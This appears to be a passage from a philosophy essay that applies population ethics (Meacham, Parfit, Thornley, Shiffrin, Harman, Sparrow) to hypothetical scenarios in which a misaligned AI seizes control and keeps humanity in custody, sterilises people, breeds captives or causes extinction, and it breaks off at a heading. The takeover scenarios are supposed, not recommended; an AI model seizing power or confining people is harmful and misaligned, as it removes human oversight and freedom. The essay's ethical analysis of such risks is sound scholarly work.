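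Caring about people under a description is ordinary. A council builds a school for the pupils, whoever they turn out to be. A mother who hopes that her children will be free has the same sort of concern, but her interest may end when she dies. The *de dicto* comparison gives everyone a reason, and that reason is as strong for the fortieth generation as for the first.

However, the comparison depends on how we describe the people being compared. "The people in the bunker" describes nobody in the free future. Even with "the next generation", if it has a thousand members under custody and billions in freedom, we have to decide whether a generation fares worse when its average member does or when its members have less total welfare.

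Any wide view has to take account of people who would have lived but never will. Much of Hare's paper attacks the opposite view, *moral actualism*, on which only an act's effects on actual people determine whether it is right. One of his objections is that an act's moral status could then depend on whether anyone performs it. The worked example shows how, if we count a life at 30 as a gain of 30 over never existing. If the AI takes over, the actual people are the existing people, who lose 300 between them, and the descendants, who gain 300, so the takeover comes out even. If the AI does not take over, the actual people are the existing people and the later people of the free future. A takeover would have cost the existing people 300 and the later people 800, so actualism counts it as seriously bad in this case, where it never happens, but not in the case where it does.

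### Matching people across futures

In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham objects that a *de dicto* claim isn't really person-affecting. When we say that a fourteen-year-old mother could have waited and given *him* a better start in life, we seem to have one particular child in mind. Meacham wants to vindicate that thought, and does so in two stages.

The first stage measures the harm in each outcome. The harm to a person is how far her welfare falls short of the highest welfare she has in any outcome open to the agent, counting her welfare as zero where she doesn't exist. We add up the harms to everyone who exists in the outcome, and only the options with the smallest total are permissible. Failing to create a happy person adds nothing to the total, because it covers only people who exist in that outcome.

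If only the very same woman can count as "her" in another future, a descendant's peak is 30 and she suffers no harm. The second stage therefore changes whom we compare her with. It uses counterparts, as Wrigley does, so that people in other possible worlds can stand in for her. Meacham selects these stand-ins by four rules:

1. Each person has at most one counterpart in another outcome, and no two people share one.
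2. Someone who exists before the decision has herself as a counterpart (strictly, someone indistinguishable from her up to that time).
3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. If several pairings satisfy the first three rules, we use one that gives the outcome the least total harm.

By the third rule, each of the ten descendants has a counterpart among the ten later people of the free future. Her peak is therefore 80, and at 30 she falls 50 short. The table shows the harm in each future, first when all three are possible and then when the AI can no longer bring about the free one.

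| Future | Harm to existing people | Harm to later people | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All three possible* | | | |
| Free future | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Custody | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Extinction | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| *Only two possible* | | | |
| Custody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction | 300 | 0 | 300 |

When freedom is possible, it is the only permissible choice. But custody does more total harm than extinction, because descendants in custody fall short of the lives they could have had, while extinction leaves no descendants to fall short. Meacham uses the totals only to find the permissible options, so he need not say that killing everyone is the lesser wrong. Still, an AI determined to take over with the lowest total harm would keep existing people at 50 and prevent all births, for a total of 300. This resembles the problem Horton named "backfiring complaints", since the descendants' shortfalls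 count against letting them be born.

When freedom is no longer possible, custody becomes the only permissible choice, entirely for the sake of existing people. If they had all died and the AI were deciding whether to raise new people at 30, either choice would be permissible.

So the order of custody and extinction depends on whether a third future is available. Meacham argues that a satisfactory theory must allow this kind of dependence, because of a puzzle of Parfit's called the mere-addition paradox. Consider three outcomes, each involving only future people:

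- Small: ten people at 10.
- Mixed: ten people at 10 and ten more at 5.
- Level: twenty people at 9.

Mixed seems no worse than Small, because it only adds people with good lives. Level seems better than Mixed. Yet Small seems at least as good as Level, and denying that leads to the repugnant conclusion through a series of similar steps. No ranking that stays the same whatever options are available can fit all three judgments, so anyone who uses such a ranking has to give up one of them. Total utilitarians give up the third. Meacham's theory yields each judgment when only the two outcomes being compared are available. When all three outcomes are available, it selects Small, which involves no harm, while Mixed involves a harm of 40 and Level a harm of 10.

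Meacham's view gives a few strange verdicts. Suppose a custodian can raise nobody, raise two children at welfare levels 5 and 10, or divide the rooms differently and raise two children at 6 and 9. In either arrangement with children, one child falls 1 short of her counterpart in the other, so the view requires the custodian to raise nobody. Meacham thinks this seems wrong only because we slip back into assuming that extra options make no difference. His matching does at least avoid the problem of the single cabin with a window, because it pairs the child who gets the cabin in one arrangement with the child who gets it in the other.

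### When the populations differ in size

An AI might keep a thousand people in custody on a space station when billions would otherwise have lived in freedom, or it might breed an enormous captive population for some purpose of its own. The next table applies Meacham's rules to smaller versions of such cases. It assumes that existing people fare equally well in both futures and that the AI can choose only between the two.

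| Later people in freedom | Descendants in custody | Harm in freedom | Harm in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at 80 | 10 at 30 | 0 | 500 |
| 1,000 at 80 | 10 at 30 | 0 | 500 |
| 10 at 80 | 1,000 at 30 | 0 | 500 |
| 10 at 80 | 1,200 at 1 | 0 | 790 |
| 1,000 at 80 | 10 at 90 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 at 80 | 10 at 80 and 1,000 at 1 | 0 | 0 |

The harm in custody depends on how many descendants there have counterparts in freedom. When the custody population is much smaller than the free one, the 990 people who never get to live add nothing to the harm, so it is 500 whether the takeover prevented a thousand free lives or a trillion. When the custody population is much larger, only ten descendants have counterparts. The other 990 would not have existed otherwise, so their welfare of 30 is the highest they could have had.

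Meacham's theory has an advantage over total utilitarianism in the fourth row. Total utilitarianism ranks a crowded custody of 1,200 people at welfare level 1 above the free future. On Meacham's theory, ten of those people are 79 units worse off than their counterparts in the free future, so the AI must leave humanity free.

The verdicts in the last two rows are harder to accept. In the fifth, the AI must replace a thousand free people with ten pampered captives, because ten of the free people would otherwise fall 10 short of their counterparts. In the sixth, it may breed a thousand people whose lives are barely worth living, provided that it also keeps ten in luxury. Under the fourth rule, only the ten in luxury have counterparts, and the rest have no complaint unless the AI could have given them better lives. This exception would often protect them in practice, since an AI that can keep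 ten people at 80 can probably raise the others above 1.

### Reasons that depend on someone's existing

Hare and Meacham explain the gap of 50 by comparing the descendants with someone in the free future. Johann Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, instead asks what kind of reason a person's well-being gives us. He argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and rejects the idea that well-being is something to promote by producing more of it.

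I have a reason to keep any promise I make, but no reason to make promises just so I can keep them. Similarly, we have a reason to see that a child's life goes well if there is going to be a child, and we can satisfy that reason by having no child.

To deal with the non-identity problem, Frick adds the Selection Requirement, which Thornley quotes. When we choose which of two possible people to create, we have a reason to create the one for whom we can better meet the moral standard that their existence would bring into force. An AI acts against this reason if it takes over and brings about lives at 30 when it could have brought about lives at 80. The requirement does not apply to an AI choosing between lives at 30 and no lives at all, because it isn't selecting between possible people.

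The verdict on custody against extinction then depends on where the standard is set. If a confined life at 30 meets it, the descendants give the custodian no reason either way. If such a life falls short, they give the custodian a reason to prevent their births and no reason to allow them. The requirement covers a choice between two possible people. We can extend it to two groups of equal size by pairing their members, but it doesn't tell us how to choose between a thousand captives and billions of free people.

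Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise Frick's account but judge it more plausible than earlier ones. *Against Conditional Beneficence* accuses Frick of equivocating about the view he opposes. He introduces "state-regarding reasons" as reasons to bring valuable things into existence, but later seems to use the term to draw a different distinction. This would matter to the argument because someone can deny that people are mere containers for well-being and still think that the good life a child would have is a reason, for her own sake, to create her.

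### Existence as a benefit

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit proposed to solve the non-identity problem with an impersonal principle: if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would otherwise have lived. By 2017 he thought this was a bad mistake, because many people believe that effects on well-being matter only because of how they affect people. He intended his Wide Principle to explain, in terms these people could accept, why such an outcome is worse.

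Parfit thinks that a good life is good for the person who lives it, whether or not the alternative would have been bad for her. The obvious objection is that a benefit must leave someone better off than she would have been, and a person who never exists isn't badly off. Parfit replies that the goodness of a life is like a weightlifter's strength, which depends only on what she can lift, and not like the quality of a football team, which depends on the teams it can beat. On this view the takeover gives each descendant a benefit of 30, and the free future would have given each of its later people a benefit of 80. The takeover isn't worse *for* anyone in later generations, but it does less good for people than leaving humanity free would have done.

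When the populations differ in size, "benefiting people more" can mean two things. On the Wide *Collective* Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater sum of benefits. On the Wide *Individual* Principle, it is in one way better if it benefits each person more. Parfit combines these into the Wide *Dual* Principle, on which we have to weigh both considerations when they conflict.

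Parfit's principle compares outcomes by the total benefit to people and by the benefit to each person. In the worked example, both measures favour freedom, since the ten later people of the free future would have 800 in total and 80 each, while the ten descendants in custody have 300 in total and 30 each. Both also favour freedom in the space station case, where a thousand free people would live at 80 and ten captives at 30. So Parfit's principle, unlike Meacham's, counts the loss of the people who would have lived only in freedom. If the ten captives lived at 90, the benefit to each would slightly favour custody, but their total would be only 900, compared with 80,000 for the free people. Parfit finds it plausible that much greater benefits to all outweigh slightly greater benefits to each, in which case freedom would be better.

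In the crowded custody, 1,200 people at level 1 have 50% more in total than ten people at level 80, but each has an eightieth as much. Parfit discusses a more extreme choice, between a million people at level 1,000 and a hundred billion at level 1. The larger population gets about a hundred times the total benefit, but each member gets about a thousandth as much, and Parfit judges the outcome with the smaller population better. He offers no formula for these trade-offs and found some of them hard, such as the choice between some number of people at level 100 and twice as many at level 75.

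In the worked example, custody is better than extinction on both parts of the principle. Total welfare is 800 under custody and 200 under extinction, and everyone has at least 30 under custody but only 20 under extinction. But if existing people would live at 50 whether or not the custodian allowed births, adding ten descendants at 30 would raise the total from 500 to 800 and lower the average from 50 to 40. If "benefits to each" means the average, the two parts then conflict, and the descendants' good lives need not make custody better. Parfit sets unequal outcomes aside in his paper, so he does not settle how to read the Individual Principle here.

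Others accept that later people's benefits matter but give them less weight than losses to particular people. If the gap between 30 and 80 counted for half, custody would be worse than freedom by 550 instead of 800. Parfit calls this a Two-Tier View and argues that it leads in a circle. Take three outcomes:

- A: Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80.
- B: Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60.
- C: Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80.

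In A, Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80. In B, Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60. In C, Harry lives to 80 and Dick to 60. Since Tom's gain of twenty years has extra weight, B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B because of Harry's gain, and A is better than C because of Dick's. Parfit thinks the three are plainly equal, since each contains one life of 60 years and one of 80.

He is more willing to accept a similar claim about what we ought to *do*. We may sometimes be right to help people who already exist instead of giving more to people who don't, just as parents may save their own child instead of two strangers. But he warns that if every generation does this, they may together wreck the Earth.

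### Is anyone in particular worse off?

All these theories imply that something is wrong with the takeover, without identifying anyone in later generations who would have been better off without it. A critic may therefore think they are no longer person-affecting.

Meacham's theory comes closest to identifying a victim, since each descendant has a counterpart at 80. Suppose, though, that five of the later people in the free future would have had 100 and the other five 60. Some descendants then fall short by 70 and others by 30, but the rules don't determine which, because every pairing satisfies them and gives a total of 500. Meacham thinks this leeway is unproblematic because it never affects what we should do. But it means that the woman in the bunker can use his theory to work out how much the takeover harmed her generation, but not how much it harmed her. He concedes that it isn't unreasonable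 to call such a theory only "person-affecting-ish", but replies that if it solves Parfit's problems, it is interesting whatever we call it.

This is a fair reply to the question of whether to prevent a takeover, but it is less useful to a descendant who wants to know what she herself can complain about. If a stranger would have had 80 in another possible history, that doesn't seem to be the descendant's loss. It counts as hers only because we have decided to pair her with the stranger.

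Parfit admits that the thought "no wrong without someone wronged" has considerable force, but he denies that it covers all of morality. We can avoid giving people grounds for complaint by doing nothing, whereas we must do them good to give them grounds for gratitude. An AI that left humanity free would have given later people lives at a welfare level of 80, for which they could be grateful. Parfit considers the people who would exist in each future, even though no one would exist in both.

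### Splitting the takeover into two steps

Thornley's objection to wide views concerns choices made one after another. In Two-Shot Non-Identity, you first decide whether to create Amy, whose life would be at welfare level 1, and then whether to create Bobby, whose life would be at level 100. A wide view in Thornley's sense permits either choice each time, since it never requires us to create happy people. But if you create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, you produce the same outcome that wide views forbid when you can create only one of them.

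Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby, who would be happier. If the levers are tied together, you can only pull both or neither, so you are choosing between Amy and Bobby, and a wide view forbids you to pull. A *permissive* wide view allows you to pull both if they are untied, so whether you act wrongly depends on whether the levers are tied. A *restrictive* wide view forbids pulling both either way, but it gives too much weight to your past choices. If a friend asks whether she may have a child, you have to find out whether she once declined to have a happier one. If she did, the restrictive view forbids her to have this child, however wonderful its life would be.

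Thornley argues that no compromise escapes both problems. If tying the levers makes no moral difference, then pulling both is wrong even when they are untied, so it is wrong to pull the right lever once you have pulled the left. If past choices also make no difference, then it is wrong to pull the right lever whatever you did before. You would then be required to create Bobby, but on a wide view you are not.

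A takeover could have the same structure. Suppose an AI makes everyone infertile and takes charge of the world's frozen embryos, but otherwise leaves existing people at a welfare level of 80. Fifty years later, it decides whether to raise ten descendants in confinement at a level of 30. The infertility prevents the births of ten people who would have had lives at 80, but wide views do not require anyone to create happy people. Raising the descendants gives decent lives to ten people who would otherwise not exist. Neither decision seems wrong as far as later people's welfare is concerned, yet together they replace lives at 80 with lives at 30.

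Permissive and restrictive views both have implications that are hard to believe. On a permissive view, the AI can avoid this objection to its takeover by waiting between the two decisions. On a restrictive view, once the AI has prevented the free future, it must let humanity die out, even though it could give people lives worth living.

One answer is that the AI's intentions matter. If it caused the infertility intending to breed captives later, it was carrying out a plan to replace free people with confined ones. Thornley doubts that intentions can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, though he accepts that they affect blame. Another answer is *resolute choice*, the view that an agent should choose a permissible plan and keep to it, even when departing from it would otherwise be permissible. But the only permissible plans that begin with infertility end without descendants, so a resolute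 custodian would still have to let humanity die out. Thornley also asks for whose sake past choices could matter. In his own example, they can't matter for Amy's sake, because she already exists when you decide about Bobby and nothing you do will affect her. Hare's comparison and Frick's requirement can't explain the verdict either, because you are no longer choosing between two children.

Thornley credits Olle Risberg with the suggestion that the string matters because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Thornley replies with a case involving four buttons, one each for creating Amy alone, Bobby alone, both or neither. If the extra options made the difference, it would be permissible to press the button for Amy alone, which no defender of wide views would want to allow.

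Meacham's theory seems to have a better answer, because it judges each decision by the options open at the time. When the AI is deciding whether to make people infertile, freedom is still possible. If it will later raise the ten descendants, each will fall 50 short of their peak, so causing the infertility is wrong. Fifty years later, freedom is no longer possible, the descendants' peak is 30, and raising them harms nobody. The theory therefore locates the wrong in the takeover rather than in the births, as most people would. The drawback is that the takeover's wrongness depends on what the AI does fifty years later. If it never raises anyone, it has done later people no harm. Meacham also assumes that agents know what each option will lead to, so his paper leaves open how to judge an AI that hasn't yet decided whether to raise anyone.

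Splitting the choice makes no difference on Parfit's principle. If we add up benefits, later people lose 800 from the infertility and the births restore 300, a net loss of 500 however long the AI waits. This result depends on treating the creation of good lives as making things better, which wide views in Thornley's sense do not do. Thornley concludes that we should give up this neutrality about creating good lives and accept that, other things being equal, we must create people who would have them.

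The problem would hardly arise in most takeovers. If people go on conceiving children in the ordinary way, a single seizure of power prevents the free future and leads to custody, and the custodian never separately decides to create human descendants. The problem matters more when an AI kills everyone and grows new people from stored genetic data a thousand years later. A defender of permissive wide views would then have to say that the gap between 30 and 80 counts against neither the killing nor the regrowth.

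### Comparison with the total view

Once we give up neutrality about creating happy people, we might wonder whether to keep any person-affecting principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many moral philosophers in the 1980s thought an impersonal theory, such as the total view, was the obvious answer to the non-identity problem. On the total view, the free future has a value of 1,600, custody 800 and extinction 200. Parfit's principle ranks them in the same order.

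The total view and Parfit's Dual Principle differ over crowded custody. If existing people have 50 each and every descendant has a life at 1, the total view prefers custody to the free future once there are more than 1,100 descendants. Parfit can say that the loss to each person matters more. He claimed only that the Dual Principle does not itself imply the repugnant conclusion, and allowed that the principle might serve as a premise in an argument for that conclusion. *On Parfit’s Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle* (2020) argues that even the best version of the principle leads to the repugnant conclusion, although anyone who accepts the principle has a better justification for embracing that conclusion. If so, Parfit's principle also ranks custody above the free future when there are enough descendants, but it requires many more of them than the total view does.

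## Can custody wrong descendants without making them worse off?

If the custodian boiled the oceans before it allowed any births, a woman born in the bunker cannot complain that it refuses to release her or that the takeover made her worse off. Any complaint of her own must be about the condition she is in, even though she could never have been in a better one.

Some philosophers think people can have a complaint about an act that did not make them worse off. Whether they are right matters especially to anyone who agrees with Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024) that the reasons for an act depend wholly on what particular individuals could say for or against it.

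### Gold bricks and bad states

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, imagines a rich man who can give away his money only by dropping gold bricks from a balloon. One brick breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who would not otherwise have got any gold. Unlucky may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man has still harmed him and that Unlucky can rightly claim damages (*Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, MIT OpenCourseWare course handout).

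A rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of the water would not owe her damages. Shiffrin's explanation is that the rescuer prevents a greater harm, while the rich man, who breaks someone's arm by dropping gold from a plane as a gift, only confers a benefit. We may generally inflict a lesser harm on someone without her consent to save her from a greater one, but not to give her a "pure benefit", meaning a benefit other than the prevention of harm. Never being conceived harms nobody, so creating a person does not save her from anything. A custodian that justifies a woman's confinement by pointing to her worthwhile life is therefore in the rich man's position.

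According to the handout, the example may not prove this much. Dropping bricks on people is objectionable even if every brick misses, because it might kill them. The drowning woman would also agree to a broken arm if anyone could ask her, while Unlucky might not. Shiffrin replies that the two cases still differ even if consent is equally likely in both. Her reply matters for custody because a descendant who is glad to be alive might well have agreed to their whole life, including the confinement.

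Confinement may not always count as a harm on Shiffrin's definition. She takes harms to be conditions that open a "significant chasm or conflict" between a person's will and her circumstances. A woman who longs to leave the bunker is in such a condition, but her neighbour, whom the custodian has raised to want nothing outside it, may not be. If so, the custodian could reduce the harm by managing what people want.

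Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, relies less on what people want. She holds that an act harms someone if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without the act. A surgeon who removes an appendix harms the patient by cutting him open, but acts permissibly because the patient would suffer more and soon die without the operation.

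Harman's main case is a lax policy on radioactive waste. It spares the present generation mild inconvenience but causes burns, deformities and early deaths among future people who would not exist under a stricter policy. These people also get the benefits of being alive, but under the stricter policy, other people would have got similar benefits without the harms. The benefits roughly cancel out, which leaves serious harm to future people against mild inconvenience to the present generation.

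A takeover that leads to painful custody has the same structure. People born later in the free future would receive benefits at least as great without the pain, so the benefits to the descendants in custody cannot excuse the takeover. Harman says a larger population would not change this. If the 1,200 lives in the crowded custody include serious harms, their greater total benefit does not make causing those harms permissible.

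Harman's account has more difficulty with comfortable custody. She measures harm against a healthy bodily state and a normal lifespan, and a well-run bunker might provide better health and longer lives than most people have now. She also counts emotional trauma as a harm, and imprisonment in a concentration camp as a terrible one, partly because the prisoner did not consent to it. Someone could add lifelong confinement to these harms, but would then have to say how much confinement counts as harm. A bunker seems to qualify, but it is harder to say whether a whole planet does if its inhabitants may never leave.

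According to *Harming and Wronging in Creating*, creating someone who has a good life overall can harm her only if we can treat a burden in that life as a harm in its own right and not merely as one feature of the life. We can easily separate a locked door from the rest of a woman's life, but it would be much harder to separate a docile temperament that the custodian has bred into her family over two centuries.

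### A minimum standard for a life

Another approach sets a standard above the level at which life becomes worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Eduardo Rivera-López's view that we harm a child by creating her if her quality of life falls below "some normal threshold". Bonnie Steinbock prefers to say that we wrong such a child or treat her unfairly. Steinbock's standard is a "decent minimum", which a life meets only if it holds a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships.

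In *When Is Birth Unfair to the Child?* (1994), Steinbock and Ron McClamrock found that existence would rarely count as an injury under the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's demanding theory of harm, and appealed to a principle of parental responsibility instead. *Wrongful Life* (2004) argues that deliberately creating someone whose quality of life will be very poor is wrong even if the parents could not have had a better-off child.

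If the threshold in the worked example is 40, each descendant at 30 has a complaint. If the custodian raises everyone to 41, the complaints disappear, although people in the free future would still have had nearly twice as much. If the threshold is 25, descendants at 30 have no complaint. Steinbock's minimum may well be low enough to rule out their complaints, since a woman in a bunker can enjoy herself, study and fall in love.

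Much also depends on what "normal" means. If the people around her set the standard, a life at 30 is normal after two centuries of custody, and because everyone is confined, nobody has a complaint. Some philosophers have considered using average well-being instead, but some people fall below the average in any unequal society, including a free one. We could take the standard from the free future, but then we would be comparing the woman with strangers again. A fixed list of what a human life needs avoids these problems, but comfortable custody falls short of it only if the list includes freedom.

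### Rights and the airline ticket

James Woodward argues that an act can violate someone's rights while leaving her better off. In his example, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of Smith's race. The plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him. If descendants have a right not to live as captives, the custodian could violate it whether their welfare is 30 or 79.

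But Smith already existed and had the right when the agent turned him away, whereas the woman in the bunker had no rights when the AI seized power. David Velleman's version of the view is designed for people who do not exist yet. He thinks a child has a right "to be born into good enough circumstances", and that life is a predicament for which parents ought to equip their children. Woodward similarly suggests that we should not do things that will leave us with duties we cannot meet. This fits a custodian that has boiled the oceans, because it will owe each child a life with some freedom of movement and has already made that impossible.

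Harman objects that Woodward picks out rights to suit his verdicts. Woodward says people have a right not to be poisoned by nuclear waste, even if they owe their existence to the waste policy, but no right against an amputation that saves their lives, and he does not explain the difference. This objection is weaker in the case of custody, because the right against captivity is among the most familiar rights and does not have to be invented to suit the example. It is less clear that this right covers being born when captivity is the only kind of life available.

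Ingmar Persson also worries that a child's right not to be born in a certain condition may conflict with the parents' right to have children. Parents under custody may have that right, but the AI had no comparable right to take over, so a complaint against the takeover does not create this conflict.

### Exploitation

Kavka suggested that the couple who sell their future child into slavery exploit him. Hallie Liberto developed this into an account on which creators wrongfully exploit the people they create when they treat them unfairly compared with existing people. Rendall's *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation* (2011) builds on Kavka and combines the idea of exploitation with a duty to leave future people enough.

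The charge of exploitation fits some custodians well. An AI that breeds people for experiments, or keeps them to impress any aliens it meets, gains from controlling their lives. But an AI might keep humans alive because it cares about them very slightly, and get nothing else from it. It would be odd to say that this AI exploits people who only use up its resources. Two groups could then live in identical bunkers, and only the group whose custodian had a use for them could complain of exploitation.

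The comparison with existing people is also a problem, because a custodian may confine everyone equally, whenever they were conceived. The encyclopedia points out a similar gap for depletion, which may be wrong even if existing people gain nothing from it and are much worse off than future people.

### Domination by a kind master

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her. Philip Pettit, its leading contemporary defender, says that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful agent can choose it at will and nothing forces that agent to track the other's interests as the other sees them. For example, a kindly slave-owner who never gives an order still dominates his slaves.

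*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's theory to computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark about computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Much research on AI risk has aimed to ensure that a superintelligence would care about human interests. Sparrow argues that humanity would be enslaved even if this research succeeded, because humans would still be pets, however kind their owners were.

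One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere only for our own good. Sparrow answers that such an AI would be a benevolent dictator, and that power used in our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it. A better reply is that the AI might ask people what they want and carry out their decisions. But Sparrow thinks power must be "hostage to reason", which requires more than listening. If a government fails to convince its citizens, they must be able to check it and, in the end, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that can outwit every attempt to limit its power.

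Finally, Sparrow's opponent can suppose that the AI is certain never to want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but still thinks the AI would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. In his view, we would be free only if the AI were incapable of wanting to harm us. He doubts that we could build such an AI, and is unsure whether it would count as an agent.

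Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which free citizens pass because they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people living under a superintelligence to fail it. They would have reason to pander to the AI as dogs and cats do to their owners, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how the AI might respond.

Sparrow's argument applies even more directly to a misaligned custodian than to the friendly AI he has in mind. It lets the woman in the bunker complain that the AI has made itself her master, and this complaint does not depend on her welfare or on any alternative life. She can make it even if the AI has boiled the oceans and there is nowhere to release her to, because the AI still controls her food, her air and her children's schooling. She could also make it after a release that raised her welfare to 70, as long as the AI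 could lock her up again whenever it liked. To end the domination, the AI would have to give up its power over her as well as release her.

Domination counts against an AI takeover only if people would otherwise keep real control over AI. If people in the free future live at a welfare level of 80 under a friendly superintelligence that they cannot overthrow, it dominates them too, and domination gives no reason to prefer their future to custody.

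The blogger Beren doubts that losing power would matter much to most people. In a November 2025 post on gradual disempowerment, he argues that the median person already has almost no influence on the economy, technology, culture or government. A single vote hardly ever changes an election, and nobody asks most workers whether they want their jobs automated. Yet people are reasonably happy and find meaning in their families, work and hobbies. He asks why it should matter to them whether the unresponsive bureaucrats above them are humans or AIs.

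Sparrow could reply that having no influence is different from having a master. A recession may ruin someone though nobody chose to ruin her. Voters who can do almost nothing alone can also remove a government if millions of them act together, but no number of captives could remove the custodian. Beren says that no world dictator controls the economy, technology and culture today, and he warns that a single dominant superintelligence would have no incentive to give humans anything unless people had aligned it. His comparison works better for a world of many competing AIs than for custody under one.

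His point about happiness bears on how serious the complaint is, but it doesn't refute Sparrow, who never claims that pets are miserable. Billions of people have lived under kings and dictators they could not remove, and many of them probably considered a sick child or a bad harvest a much worse problem than their lack of political power. Sparrow's argument is more convincing on whether the woman in the bunker is unfree than on how much this should count against the rest of her life.

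### People born on a generation ship

Writers on space travel have asked what we would owe to people born into confinement they did not choose. The original crew of a generation ship would die on the way to another star, and their descendants would live and die aboard. The Prindle Institute's *Kim Stanley Robinson’s Aurora and Intergenerational Responsibility* discusses a novel about a voyage of roughly 200 years, in which one character complains that her people have been "rats in a cage" for seven generations. The essay treats the launch as another case of the non-identity problem.

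Material conditions aboard such a ship might be excellent, but the ethicist Neil Levy thinks the lack of choice is the main problem. The mission can succeed only if most of the children train to become the next crew, so they will have little say in what they do with their lives. In *Worldship Ethics*, Schwartz (2018) argues that such voyages risk wrongfully exploiting the "shipborn", and that nobody should launch one unless they will have a range of personal freedoms, including freedom in education and work and control over whether to have children.

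A custodian might find these freedoms easier to grant than a ship's captain would. A ship needs engineers and enough children to replace them, but an AI that runs the bunker by itself needs neither. It could let people study anything, take up any occupation possible inside, and have as many or as few children as they liked, and still never let them out. No ship could offer the freedom to leave, so that freedom can hardly be a condition for launching one. But an AI that could have left people on an open Earth could have offered it, so meeting Schwartz's conditions would not be enough to clear the AI of wronging them.

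In *Human Enhancement and Reproductive Ethics on Generation Ships*, Umbrello and Balistreri argue that a life merely worth living is not enough to justify having a child on a generation ship. Unlike the original crew, the children could not choose the hardships of the voyage. In their view, if the crew cannot ensure that their children will have good and fulfilling lives, they should not reproduce, even though the mission would then fail.

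They reject the lower standard mainly because it is vague and because a child born at the threshold could fall below it after the slightest misfortune. The vagueness objection applies equally to their own standard, since "fulfilling" is at least as vague as "worth living". The risk of misfortune supports a safety margin, but the margin could be much smaller than the gap between a tolerable life and a fulfilling one.

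Their conclusion also seems harsh when applied to custody. The ship's crew volunteered when they could have stayed on Earth and raised children there. The people in the bunker never had that choice. Telling them not to have children because the AI has made a fulfilling life impossible would add to what it has already taken from them.

### Gladness, enslaved parents and ordinary harm

These accounts face three objections. First, people who are glad to exist may seem to waive any complaint about how they came to exist. Second, an enslaved couple who have a child seem to do no wrong, even though the child will be enslaved. Third, nearly every life contains some harm, so an account that treats harm as grounds for complaint may imply that all parents wrong their children.

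| Basis of the complaint | If descendants are glad to exist | The enslaved couple | Harm in ordinary lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without consent (Shiffrin) | Complaint remains | They harm their child | All parents harm their children |
| Bad states (Harman) | Complaint remains | Depends on how grave a loss childlessness is | Usually permissible |
| Life below a threshold | No clear answer | They do wrong if the life is below it | Most lives are above it |
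| Right to be born into good enough circumstances (Velleman) | Complaint remains | They seem to do wrong | Covers only bad circumstances |
| Exploitation (Liberto) | Complaint remains | They do no wrong | Most parents exploit nobody |
| Domination (Sparrow) | Complaint remains | The wrong is the owner's | Illness and grief are not domination |

Parfit's waiver objection is that if we can see in advance that respecting someone's right would not serve her interests at all, perhaps we may treat her as having waived it. The encyclopedia gives the analogy of an unconscious patient who needs immediate heart surgery. Cutting her open may technically violate a right, but the surgeon does nothing wrong.

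The comparison with surgery is weaker than it looks, because the surgeon prevents a greater harm of the same kind, whereas the custodian's captives would have faced no greater harm if nobody had conceived them. Harman adds the case of a man whose understanding of life deepens so much in a Nazi concentration camp that he is better off overall and does not wish the Nazis had left him alone. The Nazis still wronged him, and Harman thinks they would have wronged him even if they had foreseen the benefit and acted to bring it about.

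This shows that neither gladness nor an overall benefit is enough to cancel a complaint. But the Nazis interrupted the prisoner's free life, whereas the woman in the bunker never had one. The philosopher David Wasserman notes that an unavoidable hardship may seem a "perfectly acceptable price" for a life the child could not have had without it. Someone could accept Harman's verdict on the camp and still say this about the takeover.

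Velleman denies that a child waives her birthright by being glad she was born. Liberto's account also avoids the objection, provided the exploitation is wrongful in itself. A contented subject still has a master. The custodian may also have controlled everything the woman has learned about freedom, so her gladness is weak evidence that she has waived anything.

The enslaved couple are a harder case for Velleman, because their child is not born into good enough circumstances. A defender of rights could say that the child has only a right not to be held as a slave, which the owner violates and the parents don't. With only this narrower right, the woman whose custodian has boiled the oceans can still object to how it rules the bunker, but her objection to having been born with nowhere else to live depends on the broader right to be born into good enough circumstances.

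Harman would ask what the couple would lose by having no children. She discusses Patty, who has a permanent condition that would make any child she conceived deaf. For Harman, whether Patty may conceive depends on how serious it would be for her never to raise a child and how serious a harm deafness is. Slavery is far worse than deafness, so Harman's method might count against the couple. An account based on exploitation more clearly favours them, since they gain no unfair advantage from their child's slavery. On an account based on domination, the owner commits the wrong because the owner holds the power.

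Shiffrin accepts that all parents impose burdens on their children without consent. She thinks this helps explain why biological parents in particular have to support a child. The handout answers that we may be more certain that ordinary parents owe no damages than we are of her premises. Harman's response is easier to accept. Most people suffer fairly mild harms, and no couple can create a child who will suffer none, so the expected benefits of the child's life can justify having her. A free couple can justify having an ordinary child this way, but the AI cannot use the same argument to justify the takeover, because it could have left humanity free to have children who would never be captives.

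### If the alternative is extinction

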